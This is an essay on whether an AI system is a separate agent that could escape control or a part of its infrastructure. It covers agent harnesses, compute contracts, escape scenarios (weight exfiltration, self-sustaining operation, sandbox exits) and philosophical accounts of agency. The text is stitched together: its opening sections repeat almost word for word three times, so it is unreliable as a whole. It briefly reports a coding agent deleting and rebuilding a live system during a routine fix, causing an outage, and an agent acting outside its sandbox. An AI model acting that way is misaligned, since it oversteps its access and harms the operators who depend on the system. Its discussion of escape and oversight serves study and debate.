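# Whether AI is a separate agent that could break free or a part of its infrastructure

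## What an AI system runs on and what the dispute is about

People in AI safety and AI governance disagree about whether an advanced AI system is a separate agent that could break free of its makers or a part of the infrastructure that keeps it running. Some describe such a system as an actor that has aims, may come to have reasons to leave, and has to be contained. Others reply that there is no separate thing that could leave, because what we call "an AI" is chips, data, software, money and firms working together. The answer affects what governments regulate and what safety researchers test for. It is easy to argue about this in the wrong terms, because both sides use "model", "system" and "agent" loosely and people typing into a chat window can't see most of the machinery.

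### One step of a task

The systems in question are mostly large language models. These are neural networks, mathematical functions with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train a model on text until it predicts well which word or word fragment (a "token") comes next. After training, the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. Running the model to produce output is called inference. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the computer draws a token from the model's predictions, appends it to the input and repeats. The weights do not change during inference, so the model by itself carries no memory from one conversation to the next.

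A model of this kind produces text and nothing else. To get an AI agent, somebody has to write a program around it, which engineers call a harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the popular formula, "Agent = model + harness", and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) agrees that a language model alone is no agent until surrounding software supplies it with memory and tools. (Philosophers use the word more widely, for anything that acts.)

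OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a good example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works message by message. A user on a laptop asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a file called README.md. The harness, which runs on that laptop, gathers text: the request, a list of available tools, the name of the current folder, standing instructions, and a note on what the user permits. The user owns the laptop and can stop the work by closing the program.

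The harness then sends the bundle and an account credential over the internet to OpenAI's servers. Software there puts the pieces in order and adds its own system message. At this point OpenAI, too, could stop the task by refusing the request or closing the account.

Next the text reaches the weights, which sit in the memory of accelerator chips, processors built to do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. The chips are in a data centre, which commonly belongs to a third company that rents capacity to the developer and could also shut the system down. The model then produces tokens, which in Bolin's example form a structured request to run a command that prints the contents of README.md. Nothing has happened to any file yet. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in its programmers' guide *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own."

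The reply returns to the laptop, where the harness reads the command and runs it if the permissions allow. The harness then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the server again, because Codex does not rely on the server to store earlier exchanges. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call.

The user pays the developer for all this, by subscription or by the token, and the developer pays the landlord. The amount the user pays can be small. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, estimates that a highly active agent produces about five million output tokens a day, at a cost of about $75.

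A model's tool calls do not always wait for permission, and no single sandbox necessarily limits them all. The Codex sandbox covers the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, but tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Some tools run entirely outside the user's machine. When a Claude model calls for a web search, Anthropic runs the search on its own servers and returns the result to the model, possibly several times, before the customer's program receives anything. This loop ends when the work is finished or when it reaches a cap on the number of rounds.

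Not every agent depends on so many parties. Bollinger and colleagues call the Codex arrangement "hybrid" because the tools run in one place and the model in another. A company can instead keep the agent's memory and tools inside a cloud environment that it governs. It can also buy an agent inside a vendor's product, where the vendor holds the full record of what the agent did and the client gets a filtered view. Or someone can download open weights, which the developer has published for anyone to use, and run everything at home. Then one person owns the machine, pays the electricity bill and can switch the agent off, and no outside company can see what it does. I give this last case a good deal of weight.

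## What an AI system runs on and what the dispute is about

People in AI safety and AI governance disagree about whether an advanced AI system is a separate agent that could break free of its makers or a part of the infrastructure that keeps it running. Some describe such a system as an actor that has aims, may come to have reasons to leave, and has to be contained. Others say that what we call "an AI" is chips, data, software, money and firms working together, so there is no separate thing that could leave. The answer affects what governments regulate and what safety researchers test for. It is easy to argue about this in the wrong terms, because both sides use "model", "system" and "agent" loosely and people typing into a chat window can't see most of the machinery.

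### One step of a task

The systems are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function containing a vast quantity of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on text until it predicts well which word or word fragment (a "token") comes next. After training, the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. Inference means running the model to produce output. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how the computer draws a token from the model's predictions, appends it to the input and repeats. The weights do not change during inference, so the model by itself carries no memory from one conversation to the next.

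A model of this kind produces text and nothing else. To get an AI agent, somebody has to write a program around it, which engineers call a harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the popular formula, "Agent = model + harness", and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) agrees that a language model alone is no agent until surrounding software supplies it with memory and tools. (Philosophers use the word more widely, for anything that acts.)

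OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a good example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works message by message. A user at a laptop asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a file called README.md. The harness, which runs on that laptop, gathers text consisting of the request, a list of available tools, the name of the current folder, standing instructions, and a note on what the user permits. The user owns the laptop and can end the task by closing the program.

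The harness then sends the bundle over the internet to OpenAI's servers, along with a credential for the account. Software there puts the pieces in order and adds a system message of its own. OpenAI could also stop the task at this point by refusing the request or closing the account.

Next the text reaches the weights, which are stored in the memory of accelerator chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. The chips are in a data centre that commonly belongs to a third company, which rents capacity to the developer and could also shut the chips down. The model then outputs tokens, which in Bolin's example form a structured request to run a command that prints the contents of README.md. The command has not run yet. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

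The reply returns to the laptop, where the harness reads the command and runs it if the permissions allow. The harness then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the server again, because Codex doesn't rely on a stored record of the earlier exchange on the server. This loop repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call.

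The user pays the developer for all this, and the developer pays the landlord. The amount the user pays can be small. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, estimates that a highly active agent produces about five million output tokens a day, which cost about $75.

An agent's sandbox may not cover every tool it uses, and some tools never run on the user's machine. The Codex sandbox covers the command-line tool that Codex provides, but tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. When a Claude model calls for a web search, Anthropic runs the search on its own servers and returns the result to the model, possibly several times, before the customer's program receives anything. If the work is still unfinished when the number of rounds reaches a cap, the loop pauses.

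Not every agent depends on so many parties. Bollinger and colleagues call the Codex arrangement "hybrid" because the tools run in one place and the model in another. A company can instead keep the agent's memory and tools inside a cloud environment that it governs, or buy an agent inside a vendor's product. In the second case, the vendor holds the full record of what the agent did and the client gets a filtered view. A hobbyist can also download open weights, which a developer has published for others to use, and run everything at home. That person owns the machine, pays the electricity bill and can turn it off, and no outside company can see what the agent is doing. The idea that many institutions jointly keep an AI system running fits the Codex user much better than the hobbyist.

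### Compute, data and institutions

The infrastructure behind the single step has three layers. Compute is the chips, the buildings that house them and the power that runs them. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and the November version of its filing puts its obligations to buy and lease, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company also wants its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), so the landlord in the chain above may sometimes be the developer.

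An AI agent uses data in training and again while it works. Developers train the weights on large amounts of text and then on records of completed tasks. Anthropic mentions "thousands of successful trajectories" in which Claude used the company's standard tools, such as the one for running commands. These are a small fraction of the training data, and leading developers seldom publish the total. While the agent works, the harness gives the model files, search results and database records. Much of this data belongs to the user or the user's employer, who can withhold it.

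The institutional layer consists of firms, staff, contracts and laws. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing clusters under a contract with a 90-day exit period for either side, as inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* summarises it. Anthropic is more tightly bound to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it owes at least $276.2 billion in total whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the capacity arrives, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. States have power over all of these parties, as the headline of Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, put it: "The government can shut it down".

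So many people could stop a commercial model, but it is less clear whether they would. A company with bills like these has a strong reason to keep its models in use, whatever the models' aims, if they have any.

### A model, a running copy and an agent

Discussing whether an AI could "get out" requires saying what would get out. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) considers which thing in a language model would be the mind if there were one, and its distinctions are useful here too. The model is the abstract function defined by its architecture and weights, and it stays the same however many people use it. A physical instance, called a "running copy" below, is a particular piece of hardware running the model over some stretch of time. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses.

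Conversations do not correspond one-to-one with running copies of a model. In an example that Beckmann and Butlin take from the philosopher David Chalmers, a conversation may have its first pass through the model in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California. A single chip may also be processing many strangers' conversations in parallel. Some services switch models partway through a conversation, sending a hard question to a slower model that reasons at greater length. A rack of machines that someone identifies as the AI's location is therefore handling parts of many conversations, and quite possibly does not handle all of any one of them.

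An agent is a model together with a harness, a task, tools and permissions, so two agents running on the same weights can have entirely different capabilities.

The phrase "breaking free" can refer to three different events. The first is exfiltration, in which a person or an agent copies the weights to computers that the developer does not control. The copied file does nothing until it runs on suitable chips. Keeping it running without its makers' consent is a second event, which would require something to secure compute, money, power and repairs. The third is a sandbox exit, in which an agent acts outside the test environment meant to confine it while its weights stay where they were, as in the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A person can think sandbox exits are commonplace and still consider it a fantasy that a copied model could be kept running without its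 makers' consent.

### Two views and three questions

On the separate-agent view, advanced AI is best treated as an actor with its own aims, distinct from its makers and the machines it runs on. Those who hold this view worry that these aims will diverge from ours as the systems grow more capable. Some expect a singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and ordinary prediction fails. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expresses the core of this view when he writes that people want to hear that AI is "just a tool", but that they face "a real and mysterious creature" (Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*).

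## What an AI system runs on and what the dispute is about

People in AI safety and AI governance disagree about whether an advanced AI system is a separate agent that could break free of its makers or a part of the infrastructure that keeps it running. Some describe such a system as an actor that has aims, may come to have reasons to leave, and has to be contained. Others answer that nothing there could leave, because what we call "an AI" is chips, data, software, money and firms working together. The answer affects what governments regulate and what safety researchers test for. The dispute is easy to conduct in the wrong terms, because both sides use "model", "system" and "agent" loosely and people typing into a chat window can't see most of the machinery.

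### One step of a task

The systems in question are mostly large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it on text until it predicts well which word or word fragment (a "token") comes next. After training, the weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. Inference means running the model to produce output. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the computer draws a token from the model's predictions, appends it to the input and repeats. The weights do not change during inference, so the model by itself carries no memory from one conversation to the next.

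A model of this kind produces text and nothing else. To get an AI agent, somebody has to write a program around it, which engineers call a harness. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the popular formula, "Agent = model + harness", and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) agrees that a language model alone is no agent until surrounding software supplies it with memory and tools. (Philosophers use the word more widely, for anything that acts.)

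OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a good example because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works message by message. A user at a laptop asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a file called README.md. The harness, a program running on that laptop, gathers text: the request, a list of available tools, the name of the current folder, standing instructions, and a note on what the user permits. The user owns the laptop and can end the task by closing the program.

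The harness then sends the bundle and an account credential over the internet to OpenAI's servers. Software there puts the pieces in order and adds its own system message. OpenAI too could stop the task at this point, by refusing the request or closing the account.

Next the text reaches the weights, which are stored in the memory of accelerator chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications at once. The chips are in a data centre that commonly belongs to a third company, which rents capacity to the developer and could also shut the system down. The model then produces tokens, which in Bolin's example form a structured request to run a command that prints the contents of README.md. Nothing has happened to any file yet. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in its programmers' guide *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own."

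The reply goes back to the laptop, where the harness reads the command and runs it if the permissions allow. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the server again, because Codex doesn't rely on the server to store the earlier exchange. This repeats, perhaps hundreds of times, until the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call.

The user pays the developer for all this, and the developer pays the company that rents out the hardware. The user's bill can be small. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, estimates that a highly active agent produces about five million output tokens a day, which costs about $75.

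An agent's tools differ in who restricts them and where they run. The Codex sandbox covers the command-line tool that Codex provides, but tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Some tools run entirely off the user's machine. When a Claude model calls for a web search, Anthropic runs the search on its own servers and returns the result to the model, possibly several times, before the customer's program receives anything. A cap on the number of rounds pauses this loop if the work is not finished by then.

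Not every agent depends on so many parties. Bollinger and colleagues call the Codex type of arrangement "hybrid", because the tools run in one place and the model in another. A company can instead keep the agent's memory and tools inside a cloud environment that it governs, or buy an agent inside a vendor's product. In the second case, the vendor holds the full record of what the agent did and the client gets a filtered view. Someone can also download open weights, which a developer has published for others to use, and run everything at home. One person then owns the machine, pays for the electricity and can shut the agent down, and no outside company can see what the agent is doing. The idea that many institutions jointly sustain an AI system fits the Codex user much better than it fits this hobbyist.

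### Compute, data and institutions

The infrastructure behind the single step has three layers. One is compute, which consists of the chips, the buildings that house them and the power that feeds them. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and its obligations to buy and lease, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion in the November version of the filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company also wants its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, so the landlord in the chain above may sometimes be the developer.

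An AI agent depends on data both in training and while it works. Developers train the weights on large amounts of text and then on records of completed tasks. Anthropic, for example, mentions "thousands of successful trajectories" in which Claude used the company's standard tools, such as the one for running commands. These are a small fraction of the training data, and leading developers seldom publish the total. While the agent works, the harness adds files, search results and database records to the model's input. Much of this data belongs to the user or the user's employer, who can withhold it.

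The institutional layer consists of firms, staff, contracts and laws. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing clusters under a contract that either side can exit with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Other contracts are harder to leave. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the capacity arrives. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this commitment with the freedom of Anthropic's customers to leave at any time. The state has power over all of these parties, and Roytburg's (2026) article in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* carried the headline "The government can shut it down."

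Many people could therefore stop a commercial model, but it is less clear that they would. A company with bills this large has a strong reason to keep its models in use, whatever the models aim at, if anything.

### A model, a running copy and an agent

Discussing whether an AI could "get out" requires saying what would get out. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which thing in a language model would be the mind if there were one, and their distinctions are also useful here. The model is the function that its architecture and weights define. It is abstract, and it stays the same however many people use it. A physical instance, or running copy, is a particular piece of hardware running the model over a period of time. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware.

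Running copies of a model do not correspond one-to-one with conversations. In an example that Beckmann and Butlin take from the philosopher David Chalmers, one conversation may have its first pass through the model in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California. A single chip may also process many strangers' conversations in parallel. Some services switch models partway through a conversation, for instance from a standard model to one that reasons at greater length. A rack of machines that someone identifies as the AI's location is therefore running parts of many conversations, and quite possibly none in full.

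An agent consists of a model plus a harness, a task, tools and permissions, so two agents running on the same weights can have very different capabilities.

The phrase "breaking free" can refer to different events. A person or an AI agent might copy the weights to computers that the developer does not control, which is called exfiltration. The copied weights do nothing until they run on suitable chips, and self-sustaining operation without the developer's consent would require compute, money, power and repairs. An agent might also act outside the test environment meant to confine it while its weights stay where they were. This is called a sandbox exit, and it happened in the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A person can consistently believe that sandbox exits are common and that self-sustaining operation is unrealistic.

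### Two views and three questions

On the separate-agent view, advanced AI is best treated as an actor with its own aims, distinct from its makers and the machines it runs on. Proponents worry that these aims will diverge from ours as the systems grow more capable, and some expect a singularity, a supposed point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and ordinary prediction fails. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, expressed this view in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, telling a conference that people are spending heavily to present AI as "just a tool" when we are dealing with "a real and mysterious creature".

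On the embedded view, AI is part of a system of machines, people and institutions rather than a separate agent. What it does and whom it harms depend on who finances, builds, deploys and governs it, so people who watch for the moment it escapes are looking for the danger in the wrong place. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a well-known version of this view in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they call AI "normal technology" and reject treating it as something like a separate species.

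Those who see AI as part of its infrastructure disagree about how to describe it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, thinks this view is too narrow, because finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure conditions what AI can do, and that in turn makes productivity gains possible, though it does not guarantee them. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, would drop the label "AI" and speak of a worldwide digital ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software. Control is much harder to define for a regime or an ecosystem than for a tool, because a tool is a discrete thing with an owner, while a regime or an ecosystem includes the owners.

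Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one. The first is what AI is now. Both sides can accept every fact given above about weights, chips and harnesses and still disagree about whether those facts are compatible with AI being an agent.

The second question is what AI could become, and answering the first does not settle it. Clark concedes that today's systems do not think independently about how they would like their successors to be, but says he cannot rule out that they will want to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades and reject scenarios of sudden take-off. These are forecasts, and a diagram of the agent loop in 2026 does not refute either. For example, a model never runs anything on its own, but this is poor evidence that agents will stay harmless, because a harness runs whatever commands its permissions allow.

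The third question is which description is most useful. Clark says that his fears and policy ideas do not depend on whether the systems are really self-aware, so part of his case is about how we should treat them. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also argues from usefulness, but for the other side. The speaker says that people who worry about escape picture the model almost as a thing inside a server, and that seeing AI as a practice inside a network makes many other risks visible. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is unusually open about mixing description with advice. It presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription, and a reader may accept one of these without the others.

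The same event can be attributed to a separate agent or to the infrastructure it is part of. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division, working on a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues write in one place that the agent "autonomously decided" that deletion was the most efficient solution, and in another that the problem was a coding agent pushing changes without review. An engineer working from the first account would examine the model's training, while one working from the second would ask who gave the agent access to a live system and why nobody checked its changes.

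## What makes something an agent

Whether the coding agent at Amazon "decided" to delete a live system depends on what it takes to decide anything, and researchers disagree about that. Developers now call so many products "AI agents" that the word has lost much of its usefulness, as *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) argues. Older definitions are also loose. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook of 1995 defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes an even broader sense, in which any two things that affect each other are agents.

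Arguments about AI mostly rely on four narrower accounts of agency. They differ over whether an agent only has to behave in a certain way, or also needs reasons, a self to maintain, or people who treat it as an agent.

### Behaviour that furthers a goal

On the functional account, an agent is anything that selects actions that reliably further a goal. It can be made of any material and need not experience anything. Engineers who build AI agents mostly use the word in roughly this way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of a closely related view in *True Believers* (1981), although the paper is more about belief and desire than about action.

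Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance is to assume that it will work as its maker intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if something stops the clock from working as designed, such as being pumped full of liquid helium. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent. This means working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. People do this when they play chess against a computer and predict that it won't take a knight because it "knows"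 it would then lose a rook.

Dennett then claims that a system is a believer in the full sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. An obvious objection is that this would make everything a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay still, for example, by supposing that it believes it is in the best place and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictions about it that we did not already have.

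Robert Nozick objected that Martians who were good enough at physics could predict people particle by particle without the intentional stance, so our beliefs would seem to exist only for less clever observers. Dennett had invited this objection in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which makes a thing an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. By 1981 his answer was that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and sounds, and all of them have the same effect on the market. Someone who saw only particles would not see what the orders have in common. How well the intentional stance works does not depend on whether we choose to adopt it.

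On this view, it makes more sense to attribute beliefs to some systems than to others. Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "beliefs" are hardly about rooms. An engineer could give it eyes that recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. The more such connections it has to its surroundings, the fewer other places it would work in, and the more sense it makes to say that it has beliefs about this particular room.

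Language models do well by this standard. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* classes them as agent-like based on their behaviour, and concludes that the intentional stance is practically indispensable for evaluating them. One can guess much of what a model will write by asking what a person with certain aims would write, but this may work because the model learned from the writing of people with aims, whether or not it has aims itself. Guesses that are good in familiar situations may be poor in strange ones, and past successes do not show where they will fail.

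### Acting for a reason

On the intentional account, an agent acts for reasons it has. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson established this view in the 1950s and 1960s, and it is still the standard one according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A reason here consists of a goal and a belief about how to reach it. Suppose a woman comes home, wants to see, believes that the switch works the light, and flips it. This also alerts a burglar she knows nothing about. She alerts him unintentionally, but it still counts as something she does, because the same event is intentional under another description, turning on the light.

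Davidson also held that the desire and the belief must cause the action in the right way. For example, a climber might want to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believe that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not act, because they caused it only by unnerving him. Similarly, a model could write out its reasoning before it calls a tool, and the written reason may fit the call without having caused it.

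Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior by ascribing them to it. Most defenders of the intentional account also require internal states that really represent the system's goal and situation, and it is far from obvious that any AI system has such states.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some AI systems might be agents. It focuses on "language agents", which are language models with a harness that supports long-term planning. Its main example is a set of characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character observes what happens, reflects on it and makes plans. We ordinarily explain people's behavior in a similar way, by what they noticed, what they concluded and what they plan to do next.

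On the other side, Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no reasons guide a model's outputs, that the model does not own these outputs as commitments, and that people give them their meaning. A model may answer the same question differently because the computer draws each token partly at random, and Keshet denies that this amounts to choosing between answers. I find this convincing. Keshet also argues that probabilistic mappings from input to output fully characterise how a model works, but this is weaker evidence that models lack reasons. A full description of a person's neurons would not mention reasons either, and most philosophers do not conclude that people have none. Keshet is also asking what moral responsibility requires, which is much more than Davidson required of an action.

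Even if a language model's words have meaning, the model may not be an agent. The philosopher Grindrod argues that a model's words refer to things because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if this is right, it leaves open whether the model does so intentionally, and finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people ascribe to them. In 1982, Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs and desires. That ruled out dogs, but nobody at the time had to say whether fluent language would be enough for having beliefs and desires.

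### Keeping oneself going

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out three conditions, all of which an agent has to meet. The definition is meant to include a bacterium that swims towards sugar, presumably without having any beliefs about it.

"Defining Agency" (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) includes individuality among its conditions for agency, meaning that a system must itself create the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A cell does this by making and repairing its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The paper also requires normativity, meaning that the system must regulate what it does by a norm of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person, but they are not actions because they serve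 no goal.

The remaining condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in equations. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment and Q the conditions under which the two interact. Each then affects the other:

dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

So far there is nothing to tell an agent from its environment. The difference is that an agent can at certain times also change some of the conditions. If p is a condition within Q, then:

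Δp = H(S)

Someone who falls off a cliff and someone who dives off it obey nearly the same physics on the way down, but the diver used her muscles to change her situation from standing on rock to falling freely.

A cell must take in food and repair itself or it ceases to exist, so it has norms, meaning things it ought to do whatever any observer thinks. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They add that such an organisation need not be a living organism.

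Other writers do make life a requirement. Mueller holds that a thing has to be alive to have preferences. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that only living matter can have agency, because an organism manufactures itself and nobody has to give it the goal of staying alive. Jaeger says an algorithm's goals always come from somebody else, even if the programmer only asked it to find patterns in a very large body of text. He proposes dropping the term "AI agent" and calling the whole field "algorithmic mimicry".

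Jaeger also thinks that algorithms cannot handle ambiguous or ill-defined problems and that current methods are therefore extremely unlikely to produce AI with general, human-like intelligence. This forecast looks much weaker now that AI agents do plenty of vaguely specified work. The definition can still hold even if the forecast is wrong, because a system could be extremely capable and still have only the goals that people gave it.

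*Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the 2009 conditions to ChatGPT and finds that it fails all of them. People have to maintain it, and it is hard to say whether ChatGPT is the text being processed, the mathematical function or the hardware. Nothing is at stake for it, since its standard of error comes from training, and it only reacts to prompts. Adding memory, planning and tools helps somewhat with the last problem. Such a system steers its later behaviour by what it wrote earlier, like the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves himself. *Transforming Agency* still denies that this is genuine agency, because the system does not maintain itself or generate its own norms.

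One difficulty for Jaeger is that organisms did not choose their basic goals either. Bacteria seek sugar because of natural selection. Jaeger can answer that a bacterium dies if it fails and a program does not, but that difference concerns what is at stake rather than where the goal came from. An AI that broke free and secured its own power, money and repairs would come much closer to meeting the self-maintenance condition than any current system does. By the definition of Barandiaran and colleagues, it might therefore become an agent by breaking free, although it was not one before.

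### Agency in an arrangement of people and things

The relational account treats agency as belonging to arrangements of people and things, whereas the functional, intentional and biological accounts all treat it as something an individual has. The sociologist Bruno Latour called anything that makes a difference an actor. He complained that if only people with intentions could act, it would be hard to see how "a hammer, a basket, a door closer, a cat" could act. Researchers influenced by Latour look at who and what made a difference to an outcome, and treat agency as an effect of the whole arrangement.

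Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), quote this passage but object that Latour's approach leaves out power and accountability, and that crediting objects with agency can draw attention away from the people who made them. They see agency as something people ascribe to one another, which makes no sense without being answerable to others. They borrow a scheme from the linguistic anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, and having a right and a duty to act.

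Timaite and Castelle used the scheme to compare six definitions of an agent from AI research in the mid-1990s. All six included control and design. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition included any form of accountability, and it was also the only one that did not treat agency purely as a property of an individual.

They suggest questions for people who use AI agents today. Would you praise or blame the agent for how well it did? Does its explanation of what it did have much to do with why it did it? Would you give it a present and expect one back? They think at least some of these questions sound absurd at present, and that "AI agent" will become a coherent idea only when people or the law consistently hold such systems accountable.

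This account explains well how people come to treat something as an agent, and why a firm might want the public to see its product as one (Timaite and Castelle call the result "agency washing"). They say that language models are agents only for the researchers who ascribe deception and scheming to them. The account is less useful for predicting what a model will do, since a model with access to a live system may delete that system whether or not anyone considers the model an agent.

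### Five cases

The accounts are easier to compare on the same examples. Some verdicts below are the authors' own, such as Dennett's on the thermostat, and the others follow from their definitions.

| Case | Functional | Intentional | Biological | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: it has one goal and two options | No | No: it does not maintain itself | For Latour yes, since it makes a difference; for Timaite and Castelle no, since nobody holds it to account |
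| Computer virus | Weakly: it spreads reliably, with little choice of means | No, though its author acted for reasons | No: it copies itself but does not maintain itself | Part of an arrangement with its author and the infected machines; the author is answerable |
| Company | Yes | Disputed: it is unclear that a group can have beliefs and intentions | Arguable on the 2009 definition; no if an agent has to be an organism | Yes: people and courts hold it to account |
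| Model that nobody has prompted | No: it does nothing | No | No | No, until someone puts it to use |
| AI agent working for days on one task | Yes | Disputed | No, though it is more than merely reactive | The agent, its user and its developer act together; the people are answerable |

The accounts agree that a model nobody has prompted is not an agent. It is a file of weights that does nothing until someone runs it. This makes it different from a sleeping person, who is still an agent because she has the capacity to act and will wake up by herself. Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern also applies here, since we can predict that the file will stay where it is without supposing that it wants anything.

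A computer virus has hardly any agency on most of these accounts, yet viruses do spread beyond their creators' control, so something can get out of control without acting for reasons or being alive. A company consists entirely of people, contracts and equipment, many of which it does not own, yet we readily say that it pursues profit. It therefore isn't obvious that being part of a larger system rules out being an agent.

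Most of the disagreement is about agents that work for days, and which facts about them matter depends on why one is asking. Such an agent writes notes, revises its plan when a test fails, and tries another route when one is blocked. People can therefore predict its behavior far better by treating it as having beliefs and goals (the intentional stance) than by following the model's arithmetic. But a user supplied the goal, the harness (the software around the model) stores the notes, and nothing happens to the agent if it fails.

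### The charge of anthropomorphism

Critics of the separate-agent view often say that it rests on anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that lack them. Jaeger points out that people evolved to see agency everywhere in nature and are easily fooled. Careful researchers could correct for that tendency alone, but Costa (2026), in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, makes the more serious charge that researchers have built the error into their tests.

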